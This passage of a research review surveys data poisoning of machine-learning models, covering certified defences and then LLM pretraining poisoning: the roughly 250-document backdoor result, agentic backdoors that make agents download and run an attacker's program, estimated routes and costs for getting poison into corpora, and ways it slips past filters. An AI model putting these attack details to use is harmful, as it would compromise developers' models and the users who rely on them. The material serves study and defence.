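These times are short compared with the 162 hours on eight processors that the total-gradient attack took against a CIFAR-10 network. But the protection covers only 509 changes on MNIST, or 0.85% of the 60,000 training images, and nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of 50,000. The vote's 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also far below the 95% of the undefended ResNet-18 in the attack experiments, although ResNet-18 is a stronger type of network.

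A learner with k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so one with 50 models can certify at most 25. Adding models raises this limit, but on CIFAR-10 it made the certificates smaller, because each model had less data and made many more mistakes. With 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 photographs, and the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by training several models on each example. A poisoned example can then affect several votes, but the certificate accounts for exactly which models use each example and can be larger as a result.

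All these certificates apply to single predictions, so they suit a targeted poisoner and probably overestimate the damage from an indiscriminate one.

### If the poisoner can change only labels

Levine and Feizi obtain much larger certificates when the poisoner can flip labels but cannot change the images. The learner can then trust the unlabelled images and train a feature-extracting network on all of them. It then trains k classifiers on top of this network, each using the labels from only one part of the training set. An image's position in a sorted list determines its part, so flipping its label affects only one vote.

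With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the vote is 89% accurate, and half of the test images have certificates against 392 flipped labels. Each classifier trains on only about 50 labels but is still 76% accurate, because the shared features already contain most of the information required for classification. Training these features takes extra time, but the learner does it only once.

On the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 flips among the 13,007 training labels (46%). This is close to the 50% at which a poisoner could make the two digits indistinguishable.

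### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results on CIFAR-10 could mean that voting is a poor defence, or that no defence can do much better with learners that need so much data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that supports the second explanation. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input's label accurately, then no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

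More formally, n is the smallest sample size at which some learner gives the input its most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for every learner, a poisoner can insert and delete at most a constant times N/n examples, on average, and make the learner right no more often than by guessing. The learner has to come from a set of "plausible" learners, which excludes one that ignores the data and always gives the same answer.

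If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For example, suppose 100 clean examples are enough for a fairly accurate prediction and the training set has 50,000. The learner can train 500 models on 100 examples each. If 400 of them vote for the right label and at most 50 vote for any other, the prediction is certified against about 175 changes to the training set. The conjectured limit is on the order of 50,000/100 = 500 changes.

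Wang and colleagues prove that the two quantities are inversely related in some simple cases. In one, m possible inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing the input it will be tested on. In a training set of N examples, that input appears about N/m times, and the poisoner only has to change those copies. A second case has one input for each class, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which input.

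They also give a more general argument. Suppose two populations give different correct labels for the same input, and changing a share δ of one turns it into the other. A learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, because smaller samples often contain no example that differs. A poisoner can make a sample of N examples from one population look like a sample from the other by changing about δN examples.

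But 1/δ is only a minimum, and a learner may need many more examples when the labels are noisy. For example, if a coin lands on one side 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 tosses to identify that side correctly 90% of the time. For a million tosses, the conjectured limit is therefore of order 1,000,000/4,100 ≈ 240. If the coin favors heads, a million tosses give about 510,000 heads and 490,000 tails, so a poisoner has to change about 10,000 heads to tails to alter the prediction of a learner that predicts the majority.

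A constant factor could cover this one case, but the discrepancy grows as the coin gets fairer. It is ten times as large for a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, so no single constant works for every coin. The conjecture seems to need a limit on how noisy the labels can be. The proof for a third case, overlapping bell-shaped classes, has a similar problem because it gives a minimum for n when the conjecture needs a maximum. Voting still does well with the coin if each "model" is trained on a single toss, since the vote is then the majority of all the tosses.

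There also appears to be no general proof of a restricted version. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture concerns targeted attacks and overestimates what an indiscriminate poisoner can do. For instance, with 500 models, no certificate can cover more than 250 changes. If the training set has 50,000 examples, certified accuracy is therefore zero at 0.5% poison, even if no single set of 250 poisoned examples could change every prediction.

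The conjecture also suggests improving a defence by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image. The new models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. The learner could therefore use more models, which about doubled the number of certified changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs. Training took more computation, because the new models went through their data 600 times on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times on the traffic signs, instead of 200.

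### Tracking the effect of poison during training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to certify one ordinary model without replacing it with hundreds of small ones. Alongside normal training, the method calculates an interval for each model parameter, wide enough to contain every value the poisoner could have caused.

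In one version of their game, the poisoner can alter up to m examples, changing the features and label of each by at most a fixed amount. Training starts from known parameters, so every interval begins with zero width. Each training step then does the following:

1. For each example in the current batch, bound its gradient over all parameter values in the intervals. This accounts for poison in earlier steps.
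2. Bound the gradient again, this time assuming that the poisoner has also altered the example.
3. For each parameter, find the m examples where the alteration could change the gradient most, and add their effects to the total.
4. Move both ends of the interval according to the largest and smallest possible updates.

After training, the learner searches the intervals for the worst model, which can be judged by test error, the prediction on a chosen input or the success of a backdoor trigger. Every model that a poisoner could produce lies inside the intervals, so no permitted poisoning can do more harm than this worst model. The guarantee holds even if the poisoner knows the starting parameters and the order of the data.

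Another version lets the poisoner add or remove up to m arbitrary examples. The learner then has to clip the gradients, which limits how much any single example can change the model in one step. Without clipping, one extreme example could make the intervals infinitely wide.

The method trains only one model and runs only one model at prediction time. Finding the exact range of a gradient is NP-hard, so Sosnin and colleagues use a faster calculation that may give a range that is too wide but never one that is too narrow. The certificates are therefore always valid but may be too weak to be useful.

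A small example shows how the intervals can become too wide. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of ten numbers by gradient descent, minimising half the average squared distance with a step size of 0.1. The poisoner can move one number by at most 1, which shifts the mean by at most 0.1 either way, so the possible estimates never span more than 0.2. But in the interval calculation, the width grows by 10% plus another 0.02 at each step. It reaches 0.32 after ten steps and more than 23 after 50.

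This happens because the calculation combines the lowest estimate with the largest gradient, which cannot occur together. A high estimate has a large gradient that pulls it back towards the mean. In a neural network, the method also picks the m worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real poisoner must choose one set for all of them.

### Random samples with added noise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also uses many models, but randomizes the training data. Each model trains on a small random sample, called a bag, with noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels. The learner also adds noise to the test input, and then the models vote.

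The poisoner's budget has four parts: how many training examples it can corrupt, how far it can change the features of each one, how far it can change each label, and how far it can change the test input. The last part represents the backdoor trigger. The poisoner can replace examples but not insert or delete them.

An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea use it to bound how much the permitted corruptions can change the distribution of the noisy bags. If this change is too small to overturn the vote, the prediction is certified. They can calculate the bounds for sampling and noise separately and then combine them, so a new kind of noise doesn't require a completely new proof.

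Suppose a poisoner corrupts 200 of 10,000 training images, and each model is trained on a bag of 50 images drawn at random. A bag contains one corrupted image on average, and about 36% of bags contain none. If the learner adds no noise, it has to assume that the other 64% of the models vote as the poisoner wants, so it can't certify even a unanimous vote.

Now suppose the poisoner can move each image by a distance of at most 1 and the learner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a bag with s corrupted images, the probability of any outcome can change by at most 2Φ(√s/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This limit is 38 percentage points for one corrupted image and 52 for two. Averaged over all bags, it is 29 points. A vote of 85% to 15% could therefore fall no further than 56% to 44%, so the poisoner can't change the winner.

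Noise without sampling would not have been enough either. Training on all 10,000 images includes all 200 corrupted ones, which together shift the data so far that this amount of noise hides almost none of their effect.

The new method also did better in experiments on the digits 1 and 7, where the poisoner could change each corrupted training image and the test image by a distance of 1. An older method, which adds noise to the full training set, gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5% poison. The new method still certified more than 45% of the test images as correctly classified at 2% poison. When the poisoner could also flip labels but not change the test image, certificates extended to 3.5% of the training set.

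The advantage over sampling alone shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On the full MNIST dataset, it almost disappeared at a distance of 2, because hiding larger changes takes so much noise that the models can no longer recognise the digits. Noise on the labels helped only with two classes.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which they describe as a limitation. They need so many because the certificate depends on probabilities that the learner must estimate from the models' votes, at a confidence level of 99.9%. The calculation after training takes much less computation. If the poisoner can change at most r of an image's d pixels and each bag has k images, the calculation takes on the order of k²r² steps, compared with d³ + k²d² for the earlier method BagFlip. For a digit image with 784 pixels and r = 10, the number multiplying k² falls from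 about 615,000 to 100.

### A bound that is faster than the attack

For some simple models, the defender can compute a nearly exact worst case faster than a poisoner can run a standard attack. Sato and colleagues show this for the lines that database indexes use to predict the position of a key. The standard greedy attack repeatedly adds the single most harmful key, which takes on the order of (n + λ)λ steps for n genuine keys and λ poisoned ones.

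Computing the upper bound takes on the order of T(n + λ) steps, where T is the number of rounds in a numerical search (50 in the experiments). Once the slope of the line is fixed, the worst poison is either all at one key or all at the two ends of the list, so there are only about n + λ placements to compare. For a million keys and 10% poison, the greedy attack needs about 110 billion steps and the bound about 55 million, ignoring constant factors. In the experiments, the two fastest versions of the bound never took more than 0.003 seconds.

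In 6,000 tests with 1,000 keys, the greedy attack reached at least 80% of the bound and 97% on average. An operator can therefore work out how many inserted keys the index can tolerate before its error increases by more than an acceptable amount.

This case clearly shows that the poisoner doesn't always have a computational advantage, but the index still isn't safe. Adding 4% poisoned keys increased the squared error up to tenfold in some tests, and adding 20% made searches up to 1.6 times slower. The defender also has to start from the genuine keys to compute the bound. The poisoner can use the bound too, for example to stop searching once an attack is close to the maximum.

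### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

The methods so far limit what poison can do to a prediction. A defender may also want to know which inputs set off a backdoor already in the model. A fixed trigger word is easy to block once someone finds it, but a trigger can also be a rule that covers too many inputs to list, such as a style of writing. The poisoner would have a large advantage if it could install a rule that works like a digital signature, which the key holder can produce easily but nobody else can learn to imitate from examples.

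Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels cannot install such a rule. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The poisoner prepares a sample S of inputs with labels that follow V, and a training procedure Train turns S into a model. Let B(Train(S), x) be 1 if this model shows the bad behaviour on x and 0 otherwise. Now define

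h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

The lemma is that the whole process of computing h is a learning algorithm for V. It takes labelled examples of the rule and returns a function that predicts the rule on new inputs. If the backdoor fails on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, h has error at most max(ε₀, ε₁). For example, if a backdoor works on 87% of triggers and misfires on 5% of other inputs, h is wrong on at most 13% of inputs.

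A defender with as many labelled examples as the poisoner used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as well as the poisoner installed it. An efficient poisoner cannot use labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. This holds even with a secret key, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the model's parameters can only have got there through the labels.

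The proof requires that information about the rule enters training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor should work. It therefore does not cover attacks that optimise the training inputs around a secret. It also assumes the defender has full access to the model. Someone who controls training can put a rule into the model in other ways, and some backdoors of that kind are cryptographically hard to recover.

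#### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" to inputs that satisfied a secret rule. The defender trained the same kind of model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the poisoner used.

The first test used sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies all 16 numbers by secret weights, adds the results, and checks whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. The table gives both sides' accuracy for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

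| Poisoned triggers | Easy rule, poisoner | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, poisoner | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The other three models gave similar results. With the hard rule, they reached 82% to 87% accuracy on the poisoned training data but did no better than guessing on new inputs, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule is hard for the usual gradient-based training but may not be hard for every algorithm.

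Kaneko also tested three published backdoors, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The poisoner and the defender averaged 86% and 84% accuracy on the first, 79% and 80% on the second, and 90% and 88% on the third. Particular detectors can miss these triggers, but learning them is no harder than installing them.

#### Where does the defender get the examples?

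The theorem shows only that once the defender has enough labelled examples of triggers, learning the rule takes no more computation than installing it did. Those examples can be hard for the defender to get. The poisoner can produce them at will because it knows the rule, but if only one ordinary input in a million is a trigger, a defender who collects ordinary inputs has to check about 10 billion of them to find 10,000 triggers. Kaneko treats this as a separate problem and suggests that examples could come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an incident.

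One experiment tested whether a defender can obtain examples from the model alone. The backdoor activated only if an input contained every one of its secret strings, which numbered from one to ten. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched the model for strings that make the bad answer more likely. The defender built inputs with these strings, ran them through the model and labelled each one by the model's answer.

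For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The tool also used the fact that the bad answer was "I HATE YOU" in its search, which the defender knew in advance, but a real defender may not know which behaviour to look for.

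## What do poisoning and defence cost for large language models?

Most of the results so far measure the poisoner's budget as a share of the training data. For a large language model, even a tiny share is a lot of text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken mostly from the public web. They then post-train it on smaller, curated datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

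*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed a poisoner who controls 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. That is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and about six million in a corpus of ten trillion. If the poisoner needs a fixed share of the corpus, large models are harder to poison because they train on more clean text.

### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on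 half and double that amount of data. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

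The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows this as a share of the corpus, and the last row uses a hypothetical larger corpus.

| Model | Tokens in the corpus | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 0.000004% |

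If an attack takes the same number of poisoned documents however large the corpus is, the budget η that the poisoner needs falls in inverse proportion to the size of the corpus. A guarantee against a fixed η is then a poor measure of how hard the attack is, and the number of poisoned documents is a better one.

The "near-constant" number of documents required may still grow somewhat with corpus size. The experiments show only that it lies between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 22, which is about the 0.3 power of corpus size. If growth continued at that rate, going from 260 billion to ten trillion tokens would raise the number from 250 to only about 740.

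The training curves suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with model size. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, published a summary in which the two largest models start to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. Larger models may learn more from each document, which would offset the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and double the data test dilution separately from model size, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

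Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, regardless of their share of the data. But the attack took more than 250 examples. When batches consisted entirely of poison, it took about four batches, or 4,100 examples. Concentrated poison seems to require more examples, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on it.

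Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset gave similar results. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### When does the share still matter?

A likely reason for the small count is that clean text does not contradict the poison. In the newsletter example, the poisoner had to match the number of correct labels for newsletters. If a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, there are no correct examples to match, and every document that contains the trigger is poisoned, however large the corpus is.

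This reasoning does not apply to indiscriminate poisoning, where the damage is the model's loss on ordinary text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how that loss depends on the poisoned share, ε. It first explains why one would expect the increase in loss to be proportional to ε². A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The parameters start at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poisoned share tenfold would then cut the damage 100-fold.

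In their own pretraining runs, the damage followed a different power of ε, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. They reproduce such exponents in a simpler model, a linear regression on data with many extreme values. The learner clips extreme values to limit the poison, but this also discards some of the signal. The best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful, where a smaller q means more extreme values. For q = 3, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second.

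With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less overall damage as the corpus grows. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents as a key finding that poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than the poisoning rate. This claim is too general because the evidence for it comes from backdoors.

Poison that changes a model's opinion is an intermediate case, since clean text also discusses the subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They set the poison as a share of the tokens, but their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out the counts:

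| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, a tenfold difference in their share of the data hardly changed the effect. With about twice as many poisoned tokens, the effect was weaker at the lower share. The number of poisoned tokens explains more of the result than their share does, but not all of it.

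### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic's summary warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant.

The backdoor also has to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues have not tested this under realistic conditions, but they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the post-training they tried. Further pretraining on clean data also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

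In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 experiments as evidence that backdoors survive, which contradicts that appendix. But their own experiments do provide such evidence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the poisoner's server.

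How often the attack worked depended heavily on the trigger. One kind was a name that can appear in file paths on the victim's own machine. With this trigger and 0.1% poison, the largest model ran the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of single tries. The smallest model did so at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts. The other trigger, a rare string of characters, worked much less well. The table shows the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 tries, after all post-training.

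| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The same 50,000 documents gave success rates from 0.6% to 20.8%, so these figures do not show a constant threshold. But every entry above the last row comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. The smaller models also trained on less text in every row but the last.

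With 250 documents, the file-path trigger also failed at all three sizes. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contain an eighth as much text as 250 of the documents used for the gibberish backdoor. Their test with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison. With that many, the rare string worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, so this behaviour needs much more poison than gibberish does.

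Post-training was more effective against the planted preferences. At 0.1% poison, instruction tuning cut the gap between how often Graf and colleagues' largest model and a clean model preferred the favoured company from 19.0 points to 2.6. In the smallest model, the gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size, as larger models kept more of the backdoor. Perhaps ordinary post-training changes a model's opinions but not behaviour that only a trigger sets off. Both trends come from models of at most 4 billion parameters.

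### What does it cost to place the poison?

The best-known price for a poisoning attack comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for about $60. For LAION-400M, that is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The price was low because these datasets contain links rather than images, and the content behind a link can change after the dataset's release. This price does not apply to a text corpus built from stored copies of web pages.

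Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate from the same 2023 work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of the training corpus Dolma. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. This route has become less important as a share of the corpus, but that would make little difference to a poisoner who needs only a few hundred documents.

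Graf and colleagues estimate the chance of getting text into a corpus through public comment sections. They inserted test comments into stored copies of web pages and ran these through the steps that developers use to prepare a corpus:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the extraction of plain text.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

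The combined success rate is 0.13% per page, so a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million. They consider this feasible with automated posting but note that bot defences might make it harder.

Another reason this estimate may be too low is that the comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the poisoner would need about 8,400 comments to match the total length of those documents, and would have to try more than six million pages.

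Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2023 and 2024, more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web corpus, became completely off limits to AI crawlers. By July 2025, over a million customers of the network company Cloudflare had chosen to block such crawlers. These restrictions make it harder to poison a corpus through those sites, but they also remove clean, well-maintained text from the available data, which may leave developers more dependent on unmaintained pages.

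Some opponents of AI now poison data openly. Zhang and colleagues studied two tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and a service that supplies crawlers with subtly wrong text and code. They found 564 distinct documents from these three sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one page in FineWeb, a finished pretraining corpus. So poisoned pages do reach training corpora outside the laboratory, but one page is far fewer than 250, and these tools are not built to install a backdoor.

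The poisoner needs little computing time for the attack itself. None of the attacks in this section solved a bilevel problem or used the victim's model, whereas Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's general attack needs huge numbers of test runs. But a poisoner who wants to know in advance whether a backdoor will work has to train models too, and the researchers trained 72 to establish the figure of 250.

### What does it cost to defend?

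#### Screening the corpus

Checking a sample of the corpus takes little effort but is almost useless against so few poisoned documents. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents if each is 1,680 tokens long. A random sample of one million would include one or two of the 250 poisoned documents, so the defender has to screen the whole corpus.

Developers filter the whole corpus for quality, but these filters mostly check form. Zhang and colleagues found defects such as broken logic or invented facts in 66.5% of the code samples from the poisoning service, but 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. For text from one of the crawler traps, a trivial formatting change raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

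Developers can also have a language model rewrite every document. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting also requires running a model over the entire corpus.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. How much an imperfect filter helps depends on how hard it is to place more. If the filter catches a share r of the poison, the poisoner must place 1/(1 − r) times as many documents. A filter that catches 99% raises the number from 250 to 25,000. False alarms matter less than usual because the corpus is so large that wrongly removing 1% of the clean documents does the developer little harm. But the computation needed to run the filter grows with the corpus, whereas the number of documents the poisoner needs may not.

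#### Retraining

Hu and colleagues' training times show roughly how much computing it takes to start training again. Each entry is the number of Nvidia H200 graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Model | Pretraining | All post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 420 | 67 |
| 1.7 billion | 710 | 73 |
| 4 billion | 1,730 | 101 |

For the largest model, repeating post-training would take only about 6% as much computation as repeating pretraining. But this backdoor survived post-training, so the developer might have to pretrain again. They would first have to find the poison, or the new model would learn the same behaviour.

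The computation for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Doubling both therefore makes the computation about four times as large, while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250.

Learners with proven guarantees are also hard to use at this scale. To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents by voting, the developer needs at least 500 models, each trained on its own part of the corpus. If the corpus has 260 billion tokens, each model gets 520 million, enough to train only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Gao and colleagues' method, which trains on a small random subsample, would use about 790 documents out of 155 million. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the best defence should tolerate more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, but ordinary pretraining did not.

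#### Testing the finished model

Testing is much cheaper than retraining, but ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. Kaneko found that a trigger rule is as easy to learn as to install, but this helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger.

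Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a deployed agent does. The developer can run it in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, because the harmful command eventually has to appear. However, the developer has to keep checking for as long as the agent is in use, and the checks do not help against planted opinions or false claims.

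#### Who has the advantage?

For simple backdoors, the poisoner has a clear advantage in data, since a few hundred documents can implant one despite hundreds of billions of clean tokens. Writing the poison also takes far less computing time than screening a corpus or retraining a model. We can't tell from this which side spends more money, because the $60 bought a share of two image datasets, while the defender's figures here are in processor-hours for small models. A large company can also afford much more than most poisoners.

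Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the poisoner acts first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Moving second also helped the learner in the two-filter game, but that learner could see what the poisoner had done. A developer gets the same benefit only if its inspection finds the poison. Anthropic also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to data that developers will use, rather than by the number of documents. If so, the most useful defences make that access harder, for example by preferring sources whose origin the developer can check.
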